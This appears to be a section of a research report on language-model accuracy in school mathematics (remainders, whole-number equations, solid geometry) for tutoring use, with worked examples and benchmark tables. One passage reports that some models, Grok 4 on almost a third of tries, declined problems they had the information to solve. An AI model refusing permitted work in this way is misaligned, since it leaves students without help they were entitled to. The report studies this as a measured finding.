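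In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false statement in it. For example, it gave the usual solution to a well-known riddle after one important condition had been changed. Singh and colleagues noticed a similar error in word problems, where models sometimes gave the original answer after the numbers had changed. The same mistake could occur in the remainder-3 exercise, because a model trained on many examples with the answer 63 may repeat it when the wording allows 3. A tutor will often be given altered problems, because teachers change one condition in a standard exercise to see whether students are thinking or copying.

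Wrong answers are also hard to notice. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. For example, a student who expects about 737 buses has no reason to doubt an answer of 738.

### Choosing a model for a tutoring product

A company that runs a tutoring product has good reasons to choose a small model at low effort, because it pays for every token and students don't like to wait. That combination did worst on this exam, where the three small models in the table scored between 13% and 28% on the mathematics group at low effort. These scores do not predict how often the models would fail on ordinary homework, which isn't selected for difficulty. They do mean that a large model's published score at its highest effort gives a school very little information about the cheaper model a product may use. The company would need to test the exact model and effort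 setting that students will get, running each of its own exercises several times.

Raising the effort of a small model may not be the best use of money. Gemini 4 Neon at low effort scored 95.8% on the mathematics group, using an average of 787 reasoning tokens per answer over the whole exam. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest effort scored 70.3% and used more than 13,000. Prices per token differ between models, so a company can tell which is cheaper only from its own figures.

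Software can catch some of the remaining errors. A calculator would prevent many arithmetic slips, though the exam did not allow one, so we can't tell how many from its results. It would not have helped with the gift bags, where the model misread the problem but did the arithmetic correctly. Asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers would expose random slips. However, roughly half of the shortfall on the exam's strictest score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and its answers to those prompts might agree with one another.

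A second model from another company is a better check, but it is not independent, because different models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. The easiest error to catch is a wrong final answer after a correct solution. A program can compare the result of the working with the stated answer before the student sees either, and prompt the model again if they differ.

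## Tests on remainders, divisibility and whole-number equations

Most mathematics tests mix many topics, so a model can score well overall but do poorly on remainders. Zhang and Graf ran one of the few studies that separate topics and also look for errors in individual lines of the solutions. They wrote their own problems and posed each one three times. A third of the problems were Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers.

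### A remainder problem about exponents

The equation

2*x*³ = 3*y*²

fits their template. It can look impossible, because the left side starts with a factor of 2 and the right side with a factor of 3. But *x* and *y* can supply the missing factors, and the solver has to work out how many of each they need.

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the two sides must contain equally many 2s and equally many 3s. Suppose *x* contains *a* factors of 2 and *y* contains *c*. Cubing *x* triples its 2s, squaring *y* doubles its 2s, and the left side has one extra 2 at the front:

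1 + 3*a* = 2*c*.

The right side is even, so *a* must be odd. The smallest choice is *a* = 1, which gives *c* = 2. If *x* contains *b* factors of 3 and *y* contains *d*, then 3*b* = 1 + 2*d*, and the smallest solution is *b* = *d* = 1. So *x* = 2 × 3 = 6 and *y* = 2² × 3 = 12, and both sides are 432.

Each condition is a remainder problem about exponents. The first requires 2*c* to leave remainder 1 on division by 3, and the second requires 2*d* to leave remainder 2. Multiplying *x* by *t*² and *y* by *t*³ keeps the sides equal for any whole number *t*, so there are infinitely many other solutions. For example, *t* = 2 gives *x* = 24 and *y* = 96.

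The general template is *px*ᵃ = *qy*ᵇ, where *p* and *q* are different primes no larger than 11, and the exponents are at most 9 and have no common factor. Under these conditions a solution always exists, so "no solution" is always a wrong answer. The method is the same for every equation, but the numbers can become huge. For example, the smallest possible *x* in 7*x*⁸ = 11*y*⁹ is 7 × 11⁸, or 1,500,512,167. A solver who writes such numbers out in full has many chances to make a mistake, and leaving the answer as a product of powers avoids almost all the arithmetic.

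### Three templates and four models

Zhang and Graf used two other templates, one asking for the product of two five-digit numbers and the other for a pair of two-digit numbers with a given sum and product. They generated ten problems from each. Because an equation can have many solutions, they marked answers to equations by substituting the values.

| Type of problem | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
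|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Whole-number equations | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

*Correct answers out of 30. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models.*

The equations were the only type of problem on which every model made mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, did much better on them than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did no better than its ordinary one. R1 did even worse at multiplication, and Zhang and Graf thought it reflected on its steps so much that it overlooked parts of the calculation.

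The study is too small to rank models that score close together. Thirty tries at ten problems give less information than tries at thirty different problems, since a model that fails an equation once may well fail it again. The difference between 25 and 21 could come from two awkward equations. The researchers also chose templates they expected to be hard for models, so these error rates do not apply to ordinary homework. Much stronger models have since replaced all four that were tested.

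### Where the solutions went wrong

Zhang and Graf split solutions into steps and had o1 label each one as correct, procedural error, conceptual error or stuck. They left out any set of problems that a model had answered perfectly. Most steps were correct, even in sets with many wrong answers. Procedural errors were the most common overall, and GPT-4o made more of them than any other model, both in multiplication and in the equations. The clearest conceptual errors were in the equations, where every model except o1 made them.

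A person can multiply two five-digit numbers by following a rule without understanding it, but to solve an equation such as 2*x*³ = 3*y*², they have to see that it is about counting prime factors.

An expert's check of the labels doesn't show how good they were on the equations, because all 70 steps checked came from multiplication problems. On those steps, the expert agreed well with o1's labels, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.37. The expert also saw each label before judging it, which tends to raise agreement.

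Some errors also seem to have gone unlabelled. The labels showed no clear procedural or conceptual errors in o1's own solutions to the equations, yet five of its 30 answers were wrong. Zhang and Graf suggest that predicting text leaves models open to subtle numerical inaccuracies. Even so, an error must appear somewhere in each of those solutions, even if only on the last line. o1 was grading its own work, and a model that overlooks a mistake while solving may overlook it again while grading.

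### Two copies of one model

Zhang and Graf also let two copies of a model discuss each problem and check each other's work. On the equations, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 8 to 15, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 21 to all 30. GPT-4o also improved from 2 to 14 on multiplication and from 25 to 30 on the problems about sums and products.

Some of this gain may come from having a second try. On the equations, a single GPT-4o was right about 27% of the time. Two copies working independently would get about 14 of the 30 right if they always kept a correct answer when either had one, close to the 15 observed. The same calculation gives 27 for DeepSeek-V3. Correct answers are easy to recognize on equations, because either copy can substitute the values and see whether the sides match. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and there the calculation gives only about 4 correct answers for GPT-4o,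 so the discussion must have changed how the copies worked. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't test one copy trying twice or working for longer.

### A wrong remainder in a correct method

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained early Gemini models to correct their own answers. One example in the paper shows how small a procedural error can be. The problem is to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* ≡ 2 (mod 7).

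The model correctly replaced the three factors with 4, 6 and 8 and multiplied them to get 192. It then wrote that 192 leaves remainder 1, but 192 = 27 × 7 + 3, so the remainder is 3.

When the researchers asked for a correction, the model changed its method and replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying. The product became 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. This step is valid because 8 = 7 + 1, so 4 × 6 × 8 equals 4 × 6 × 7 plus 4 × 6 × 1, and the first part is a multiple of 7. Reducing early keeps the numbers small enough to divide by 7 mentally. A solver can also replace 6 with −1, since they differ by 7. The product is then −4, which is congruent to 3 modulo 7.

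A student can test the wrong answer without redoing the problem. If 192 left remainder 1, then 191 would be a multiple of 7, but 7 × 27 is 189 and the next multiple is 196. Trying another value of *n* tests the whole method. With *n* = 9, the product is 11 × 13 × 15 = 2145, which leaves remainder 3 because 7 × 306 is 2142. Getting the same remainder for two values does not prove a general rule, but comparing them would have exposed this slip.

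The second solution does not show which line of the first was wrong. A student who sees two methods with different answers might conclude that multiplying first is a mistake. A tutor should point to the error in dividing 192, then suggest reducing early to make such slips less likely. The correction prompt was also misleading because it suggested a possible "lack of understanding of the question", which the model had interpreted correctly.

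At that time, asking a model to recheck its work could lower its accuracy. Before the special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% after being asked to correct its answers. It fixed some wrong answers but changed more than three times as many correct answers to wrong ones.

Other models from the same period made similar errors. *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both miscalculated 44² modulo 187. The correct answer is 66, since 44² is 1936 and 10 × 187 is 1870. A quick partial check is that the remainder must be a multiple of 11, because 44 and 187 both are.

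### What newer models can solve

Recent models rarely fail school competition problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) on 80 problems from American high-school competitions, 15 of them on number theory. Each model got at least 95% of the final answers right on a single try, and Gemini got all 80. These problems generally need more insight than a textbook exercise on remainders, but competition problems and their solutions are widely available online and may have been in the training data.

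The researchers then asked the models to solve each problem in as many ways as possible. Users of the website Art of Problem Solving had found 217 distinct methods for the 80 problems. Gemini produced 184 valid methods and Claude 110, and the shortfall was largest in geometry and number theory. The comparison favours people, since it sets one response from a model against the pooled ideas of a community. The models also found 50 valid methods missing from the human collection. Still, a tutor who thinks of only one approach may find it harder to help a student who has started on another. Following a method a student has already written down is easier than inventing it, so these counts probably understate how many methods a model could recognise.

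Models still failed many harder problems in spring 2026. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) collects olympiad problems from 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a perfect score on the school competitions, solved 78.4% of the *MathNet* problems tested, counting all topics together.

*Certifying non-existence of integer points on curves* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, a model had helped mathematicians solve whole-number equations that nobody had solved before. They tried every available model on a list of these equations, at first without success. After repeated attempts, ChatGPT 6 Astra Pro solved one. The mathematicians tidied up its proof, worked out the general method behind it, and gave that method to the model, which then solved all the other equations on the list, some at once and some after further hints. An equation such as 2*x*³ = 3*y*², which has a standard method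 and a guaranteed solution, is far easier than any of these.

Even in 2026, a model that knows the relevant theory can get the arithmetic wrong. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another and lose the round if their own answer is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro based one puzzle on Fermat's challenge of 1657, about equations of the form *x*² − *Ny*² = 1. It recalled the theory correctly but lost the round because it made a mistake multiplying large numbers.

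### Which problems models miss

In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) tried to identify a model's weak topics from its failures. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, each problem in a large competition set five times and kept the ones it failed every time. A second model proposed explanations for the failures, such as "problems involving modular arithmetic, divisibility, and integer properties", and a program scored how well each explanation fitted the data. Llama then wrote new problems to match the best explanations, and three stronger models worked out the answers. The researchers discarded faulty problems and checked the remaining answers by hand.

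Llama solved only 45% of the new problems on modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% of the original competition set. It solved 60% of the new problems on spatial reasoning and geometric theorems, and 95% of those on plain whole-number arithmetic.

Each of these scores comes from 20 problems. The model solved 9 of the 20 modular arithmetic problems, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. This range is narrow enough to distinguish its performance on modular arithmetic from plain arithmetic, but not from geometry. The result also doesn't prove that remainders caused the failures. Fu and colleagues list longer solutions and trickier wording as other possible explanations. No people tried the problems, so the modular arithmetic ones may be harder for people too.

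Results on Olympiad problems are similar, and the cause is just as uncertain. *EEFSUVA* (2025) found an unusually high error rate in number theory, where models invented steps or missed the one observation that makes a problem simple. Most remainder exercises at school do not depend on such an observation, so this weakness matters more to a student training for competitions.

On ordinary school mathematics, small models seem to have more trouble carrying out a method than choosing one. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 64 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems from three small Qwen models. Even the smallest model usually included the right steps, but the larger ones carried them out far more accurately. A language model judged the solutions, and its judgments agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample. These results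 fit the many procedural errors that Zhang and Graf found, and tutoring products may use cheap models of this kind.

Wording can also affect whether a model gets a fact about divisibility right. Every natural number divides zero, because any number times 0 is 0. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) found that GPT-4o accepted this statement but answered "false" when asked the equivalent question of whether zero has every natural number as a divisor. The model seems to have confused dividing zero by a number with dividing a number by zero, as many students do.

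This example comes from a test in which models judged mathematical statements, all of them true, and equivalent rewordings of them. All nine models accepted 43 of the statements in their original form. DeepSeek V3 rejected at least one rewording of 4.7% of those 43, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 41.9%. The statements came from several fields, and number theory made up about a quarter of a larger set. Most models had to answer true or false with little room for written steps, so a tutor that works through an explanation might do better.

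Thomas and Thomas also found errors in the test's own rewordings by looking for those that most of the models rejected, and they left the faulty ones out of the comparison above. One version stated that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" of the two parts, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that rejected this statement were right, but a careless grader would have marked them wrong.

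### What calculators and code repair

Many tutoring systems can give the model a calculator or let it write and run short programs, which removes most arithmetic errors. *AI-rithmetic* tested addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, and every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed close to perfect, and its few errors came when it did not use the code or copied the result incorrectly.

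Without such a tool, a wrong product can look convincing. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got only 56.4% right, but its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, so a rough estimate would miss most of them. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave nearly always had the same parity as the correct one.

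A better check, known as casting out nines, uses remainders. A number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. For 47 × 86, the digits of 47 add up to 11, which leaves remainder 2, and those of 86 add up to 14, which leaves 5. The product must leave the same remainder as 2 × 5 = 10, which is 1. The correct answer, 4042, has digit sum 10, so it passes. The wrong answer 4062 is close in size and has the right last digit, but its digit sum is 12, which leaves remainder 3, so it fails. The check misses some errors, such as two swapped digits, but it catches any error in a single digit except a 0 written as 9 or a 9 written as 0.

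Code does not help when the model has set up the problem incorrectly. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school word problems with changed names and numbers. The model got 96.6% right by reasoning in words, 95.5% by writing a single program, and 95.0% by writing and running code one step at a time. The three methods ranked in the same order on the original problems. The differences are small, and the methods did not differ significantly in how well they coped with the changes, so the study shows only that code gave no clear benefit. One problem was to find how long a boy spends answering letters from pen pals. The step-by-step programs calculated correctly but gave 6 hours instead of 3 on all eight tries at the original version, apparently because they counted the letters he received as well as the ones he wrote.

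The remainder-3 exercise could go wrong in the same way. A program that adds 3 to the least common multiple will run without error but return 63 every time, while one that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on will return the correct answer, 3.

Code can also lead a model to search for an answer instead of explaining it. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models with and without code on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because code would help but not be enough to solve them. With code, average final-answer accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, but logical errors and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly every model. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged the solutions. When the researchers read the most suspicious ones themselves, they found that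 code had replaced necessary reasoning in just over half.

Models that use code sometimes check many cases and treat the pattern as proved. Small models also do this without code. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a grader gave one solution 1 point out of 7 because the model had tested a few small examples and guessed the general result without proving it.

A search can fail even on the equations in Zhang and Graf's template. A program that tries every positive integer *x* up to a million in 7*x*⁸ = 11*y*⁹ finds nothing, because the first solution is above 1.5 billion. A model that reports "no solution" on that evidence has made a conceptual error, even though its arithmetic is correct. Counting the factors of 7 and 11 on each side gives the solution in a few lines, and a program can then confirm it by substitution.

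Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution by reasoning. The judge then preferred its solutions more often, but final-answer accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, erasing most of the gain from using code. A tutoring product could avoid this trade-off by having the model derive the answer first and then check it with code. For a question such as "find all solutions", the check would confirm each answer listed, but the model would still need to show that there are no others.

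## Tests on inscribed solids and other solid geometry

To solve a problem about one solid inside another, a student has to read the measurements, choose a cross-section where the solids touch, and calculate. A mistake in any of these steps can give a wrong answer, and most tests don't show which step was wrong.

### A cube in a cone

The following example, invented for this report, shows how the mistakes differ. A cone has base radius 3 and height 4. A cube stands upright on the base, centred on the cone's axis. How long is the edge *s* of the largest cube that fits?

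As the cube grows, its four top corners are the first points to reach the cone's sloping surface. The useful plane therefore contains the axis and two opposite top corners. It cuts the cone in a triangle with base 6 and height 4, and the cube in a rectangle of height *s* and width *s*√2. At height *s* the cone has narrowed to a radius of 3(1 − *s*/4), so the corners touch it when

*s*√2/2 = 3(1 − *s*/4).

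Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives (2√2 + 3)*s* = 12, so *s* is about 2.06.

A plane through the axis and the middles of two opposite sides of the cube misses the cube's corners, though it looks just as reasonable. The cube's cross-section in this plane is a square of half-width *s*/2, and a student who makes that square touch the triangle writes *s*/2 = 3(1 − *s*/4) and gets *s* = 2.4. At height 2.4 the cone's radius is 1.2, but the cube's corners are about 1.7 from the axis, so they stick out of the cone by about half a unit.

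A student who misreads the figure and takes 3 as the diameter will get 1.39, even with the right cross-section and correct arithmetic. Another student may read the figure correctly and choose the right cross-section, but copy 2√2*s* as 2*s*. That gives 5*s* = 12, so the answer is 2.4, the same as with the wrong cross-section.

If the problem gives every measurement in words, a student is much less likely to confuse the radius with the diameter, but choosing a cross-section and doing the algebra are as hard as before. Tests that mix these difficulties can show that a model is weak at solid geometry, but not which mistakes a tutor built on it would make.

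### SolidGeo

For *SOLIDGEO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,113 solid geometry problems from school courses and competitions. They took 1,737 from six existing collections and the rest from teaching materials, mostly on the Chinese website Zujuan. They left out problems with missing or blurred pictures, off-topic questions and near-duplicates. Three language models voted on the category and difficulty of each problem, and three people checked the labels.

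Sixty high-school students provided the human scores, each answering a different part of the test.

| | All problems | Composite solids | Nets and folding | Distances and angles in space | Identifying solids and their parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77.5% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 90.2% |
| o1 | 49.5% | 48.7% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 75.7% | 24.8% |
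| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 28.2% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 32.6% |

*Share of correct answers in four of SolidGeo's eight categories. The other four are basic measurement, views from different sides, coordinates and vectors, and practical modelling.*

Wang and colleagues report no separate score for inscribed or circumscribed solids. The nearest category is composite solids, and one example task is finding the volume shared by a sphere and a cube. It also includes shapes such as a cylinder with a cone cut out of it, so its scores are only a rough guide to problems like the cube in the cone.

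Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the students on distances and angles but far worse at identifying solids. It also solved 80.7% of the problems labelled hard but only 22.1% of those labelled easy. Many easy problems involve little more than recognising what a picture shows, while harder ones involve more calculation, so the model may be better at calculating than at interpreting pictures. That may not explain the whole gap, which was much smaller for o1 (57.4% on hard problems and 46.6% on easy ones).

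The main scores come from a prompt that told models to answer directly, without intermediate steps. Asking for steps instead changed the scores of most models that don't reason before answering very little, with GPT-4o going from 25.5% to 24.9%, so the direct prompt doesn't seem to have held most of them back. Removing the pictures had a much larger effect, and GPT-4o's score fell to 9.1% with only the text.

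The researchers sorted 300 wrong answers each from o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by cause. For o1, 41% came from misreading the picture and 38% from faulty reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 34% and 44%. The remaining errors included arithmetic slips, gaps in knowledge and invented facts. Choosing the wrong cross-section would normally count as faulty reasoning, but the researchers do not report how often that happened.

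At least one of these classifications is wrong, because the answer key is wrong. In the problem, a round log is embedded in a wall. A saw cut 1 inch deep exposes a strip 10 inches wide, and the student has to find the log's diameter. In cross-section, the radius *r*, half the strip and the distance from the centre to the strip form a right triangle:

*r*² = (*r* − 1)² + 5².

So *r* is 13 and the diameter is 26 inches. The key gives 12.16, and Gemini answered 12.12. Gemini used the wrong right triangle, and the key's answer appears to come from the same mistake. The paper presents Gemini's answer as a calculation error, which would mean that the method was right.

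One bad item is little evidence of how many others there are. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize SolidGeo more broadly in *Hilbert-Geo*, saying that language models generated its answers and that errors could easily go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues say that they extracted the answers from the source documents with text-recognition software and verified the problems by hand. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the gap between models and students, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the students scored 77.5% when marked against the same key.

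### New numbers and new viewpoints

*DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) guards against memorised answers by turning 503 problems from China's university entrance exam, international competitions and training books into short programs that can produce new versions. Each program changes the lengths and the letters labelling the corners, recalculates the answer, and draws the solid from a random viewpoint. The researchers also rewrote multiple-choice and proof questions so that models had to supply an answer.

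One problem uses two spheres around a cube of edge *a*. Point *P* moves on the circle inscribed in one face, and *Q* moves on the circle through four corners that form a rectangle across the cube. How close can they get? Every possible *P* is *a*√2/2 from the cube's centre, because its circle lies on the sphere that touches all the edges. Every possible *Q* is *a*√3/2 from the centre, because its circle lies on the sphere through all the corners. The distance between *P* and *Q* can't be less than the difference between these radii,

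*a*(√3 − √2)/2, or about 0.16*a*,

and it equals that difference when both points lie on the same ray from the centre. Such a position exists, because the first circle touches an edge of the rectangle at its midpoint. A solver who pictures the two spheres needs almost no calculation.

This is only one problem, and *DynaSolidGeo* gives no separate score for inscribed solids. Its eight categories cover topics such as angles, volumes, folding and counting. The researchers tested models on three versions of each problem, for a total of 1,509 questions.

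| Model | All problems | Volume | Counting | Correct answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | not graded |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.6% | 76.3% | 11.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7% | 53.8% | 6.7% | 28.6% |

*The last column covers all problems. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's reasoning, so the researchers could not grade it.*

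Every model did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The largest fall was 20.4 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models had memorised some of the originals, which is plausible, but the new versions are also harder in other ways. In a sample program, the camera can be anywhere around the solid, even underneath it, while textbook artists choose a view that keeps the edges apart. Multiplying lengths by factors such as 37.4, as the same program does, also makes the arithmetic messier. To measure memorisation alone, the researchers would have had to change the numbers and keep the original view.

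Claude's low score may also reflect low reasoning effort. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 8,500 for GPT-5.

Counting was the weakest category for every leading model. The researchers argue that counting problems require a solver to picture hidden or rotated parts, while a volume problem often reduces to a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on counting, but its score on the same 35 problems ranged from 14.3% to 45.7% across different sets of versions. Its overall score stayed between 60% and 63%, so that score alone would not show how unreliable the model was on counting.

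Another language model graded the reasoning by comparing each solution with an expert's and scoring it from 0 to 1. A correct answer counted only if its reasoning scored at least 0.75. About 15% of Gemini's correct answers scored lower, but almost none of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking's did. The grader was also a Qwen model, so it may have favoured solutions written in a familiar style, and the researchers did not check how closely its grades matched human ones. The result is therefore better evidence that some correct answers rest on poor reasoning than of which model reasons best.

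The researchers analysed the failures of two models. Both made most of their errors by misreading figures, followed by faulty logic. Here too, the paper does not single out errors in choosing a cross-section.

### School problems with a missing figure

Most figures in school mathematics, such as graphs, number lines and labelled shapes, are simpler than these. A tutor may still have trouble reading them, or may not receive them because a student forgets to attach the picture to a typed question. Croteau and Heffernan tested both situations in *Seeing Is Solving* (2026). They started with 541 problems from an American middle-school course, each with one picture, and kept the 376 that nobody could solve from the words alone without making assumptions. Six models tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without.

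| Model | Correct with figure | Declined with figure | Declined without figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.7% | 10.7% | 96.1% |
| o3 | 52.4% | 19.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 15.6% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4 | 40.2% | 31.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 13.3% | 96.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34.0% | 6.7% | 95.4% |

*"Correct" means right on at least two of three tries. The other columns give the share of all tries.*

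Without the figure, the models nearly always declined to answer, as a tutor should before asking for it. The test made this easy by requiring every response to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable. A student's message contains no such reminder, so a model tutoring in an ordinary chat may guess more often.

With the figure, even the best model failed on more than 40% of the problems. Depending on the model, 79% to 85% of the problems came out the same way on all three tries, either all right or all wrong, so asking again would seldom have helped. Some models also declined to answer many problems even though they had all the information needed to solve them. Grok 4 did so on almost a third of its tries, which is safer than guessing but leaves the student without help.

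The three reasoning models (o4-mini, o3 and Grok 4) averaged about 13 points more than the other three. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the groups, but their test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold however large the gap, because there are only 20 ways to split six models into two groups of three.

Croteau and Heffernan then read solutions to the 83 problems that one group of models had solved at least once and the other had never solved. The reasoning models succeeded on 68 of these. In 58 of those 68 cases, the models in the other group had misread the figure, for example by taking the wrong scale from an axis. In 15 cases, the successful reasoning model had also misread the figure but still reached the correct answer. A student who follows such a solution learns to read the figure wrongly and can't detect the mistake by checking the final answer.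 The counts don't show how common misreading is in general, because the researchers chose problems on which the two groups differed.

Newer models have replaced all six, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Problems in real use can also be harder to read than a publisher's clean files. *MathReal* (2025) tested models on school problems photographed with blur, odd angles and clutter in the frame, and found that these conditions were still a serious challenge.

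### Putting the figure into words

A model that fails on a figure may be unable to detect a detail, or it may detect the detail and fail to use it. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a research plan, Croteau and Heffernan suggest that models often have the mathematics they need but do not turn the picture into a form they can reason with. They propose giving models the same figure as an image, as a written description and as a program that redraws it, then comparing how the models do. They have not yet reported any results.

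For *Hilbert-Geo*, Xu and colleagues collected 1,908 solid geometry problems and first had models solve them in the usual way. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.2% right and GPT-5 got 50.6%, while 50 high-school students averaged 81.8%. On composite solids alone, Gemini scored 60.2%, GPT-5 scored 51.2% and the students averaged 84.3%.

The researchers then had each model only translate the problem's words and figure into formal statements, such as "this solid is a cylinder" and "its height is 11". A separate program searched for a solution using a bank of 220 theorems. With Gemini translating, 77.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 71.2% with GPT-5.

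Both models therefore did much better when they only had to report what the problem contained. Xu and colleagues also ran the program on translations written by experts, and it solved 78.7% of the problems, only slightly more than with Gemini's translations. Gemini had evidently extracted nearly everything the program could use. Yet when Gemini solved the problems by itself, misread figures accounted for 34% of its mistakes, or about 16 in every 100 problems. Some of those misreadings probably occurred because Gemini started calculating before it had examined the figure carefully.

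This explanation has limits. The models had 45 worked examples of how to translate, and the paper reports only 42.1% for the system with 15. Many measurements were also in the text, so the translation did not always depend on the picture. The separate program also removes arithmetic and logical mistakes, in addition to preventing misreading.

The simplest way for a tutoring product to apply this idea is to have the model list what it reads in the figure and let the student correct the list before the model starts solving. In the cone problem, the error "base diameter 3" would be easy for a student to spot in such a list. If the model goes straight to an answer of 1.39, the student has no obvious place to look for the error. No study described here has tested whether students would catch such mistakes.

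### What newer models still get wrong

The scores in *SolidGeo*, *DynaSolidGeo* and *Hilbert-Geo* come from models released by 2025. Newer models have improved a great deal on plane figures. *GeoSym127K* (2026) lists results on geometry questions from four older visual tests, mostly about plane figures. The open model Qwen3.5-397B averaged 87.5% on these questions, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 79.5% and GPT-5 at 76.6%.

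Models still struggle with problems that require mentally rotating and combining solids. *PolyComp* (2026) tests this with polycubes, which are solids made of equal cubes joined face to face. A model sees a target solid and must choose the set of pieces that forms it. The researchers conclude that models have a gap in spatial ability even in this restricted setting. They have not yet determined the smallest number of cubes that causes difficulty. The task involves no formulas and almost no arithmetic, so better calculation would not help much.

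When a problem's text gives all the necessary information, calculation errors cause far fewer failures than they used to. As the previous section described, the best models of early 2026 rarely failed American school competition problems. A current leading model would probably solve the cube-in-cone problem if a student typed it out in full. If the student sent a photograph instead, the model would also have to read the measurements correctly from the image.

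It is harder to say whether current models reliably choose the right cross-section. The 2025 studies counted such mistakes under faulty reasoning, and *PolyComp* lists cross-sections among the subjects for future tests. Researchers could easily test this directly by stating problems about inscribed solids entirely in words, varying the measurements, and checking how often a model's answer matches the one that the tempting wrong plane would give. In the cone problem, that answer is 2.4. A copying error can also produce 2.4, but reading the model's equation would show which mistake occurred.

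### Drawing a figure for the student

A student who has chosen the wrong plane may need a picture more than another explanation. A language model can draw one by writing code that a graphics program turns into a figure. In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 954 competition geometry problems that had figures drawn by people. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, to write the code in Asymptote, a language for technical drawing.

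On average, only 36% of the programs ran without an error. A vision model compared the resulting figures with the human ones, and none of the five tested models averaged more than 53.2 out of 100 for geometric similarity. All five scored slightly lower when they were also given a full written solution. Peng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in constructing the figure rather than in understanding the solution.

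The test may understate the models' ability. Each model had one attempt per figure and could not run its code, see the error and fix it, as many current tools allow. A correct figure may also lose marks if it is arranged differently from the human one. The study shows that the drawings were poor, but it does not measure how much better the models were at solving the same problems. The researchers did not have these models solve the 954 problems, and instead compared the drawings with published scores on the 2025 AIME, an American competition that supplied a large share of the problems.

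Far fewer programs failed to run in a second study. In *Math-Vision Diagrams*, Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models written descriptions of 2,920 competition figures, some of them showing solids, and asked for drawings. Nine of the models wrote code in one of several common languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of programs that ran, at 70.7%, and two DeepSeek models exceeded 91%. Many of the failures in the first study may therefore have come from Asymptote or from the harder task, in which models had to work out the figure instead of following a description.

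When the researchers inspected figures by GPT-5.4, they found that its code often ran without any error message but drew an incorrect diagram because the model had miscalculated coordinates. Two image generators from Google almost always returned a picture, but their lines matched the originals less closely than those of the best code-writing models. Even the best model's average overlap with the lines of the original drawings was under 10%. This measure is very strict, because a perfect copy shifted slightly to one side would also score badly, so the low overlap does not mean that 90% of each drawing was wrong.

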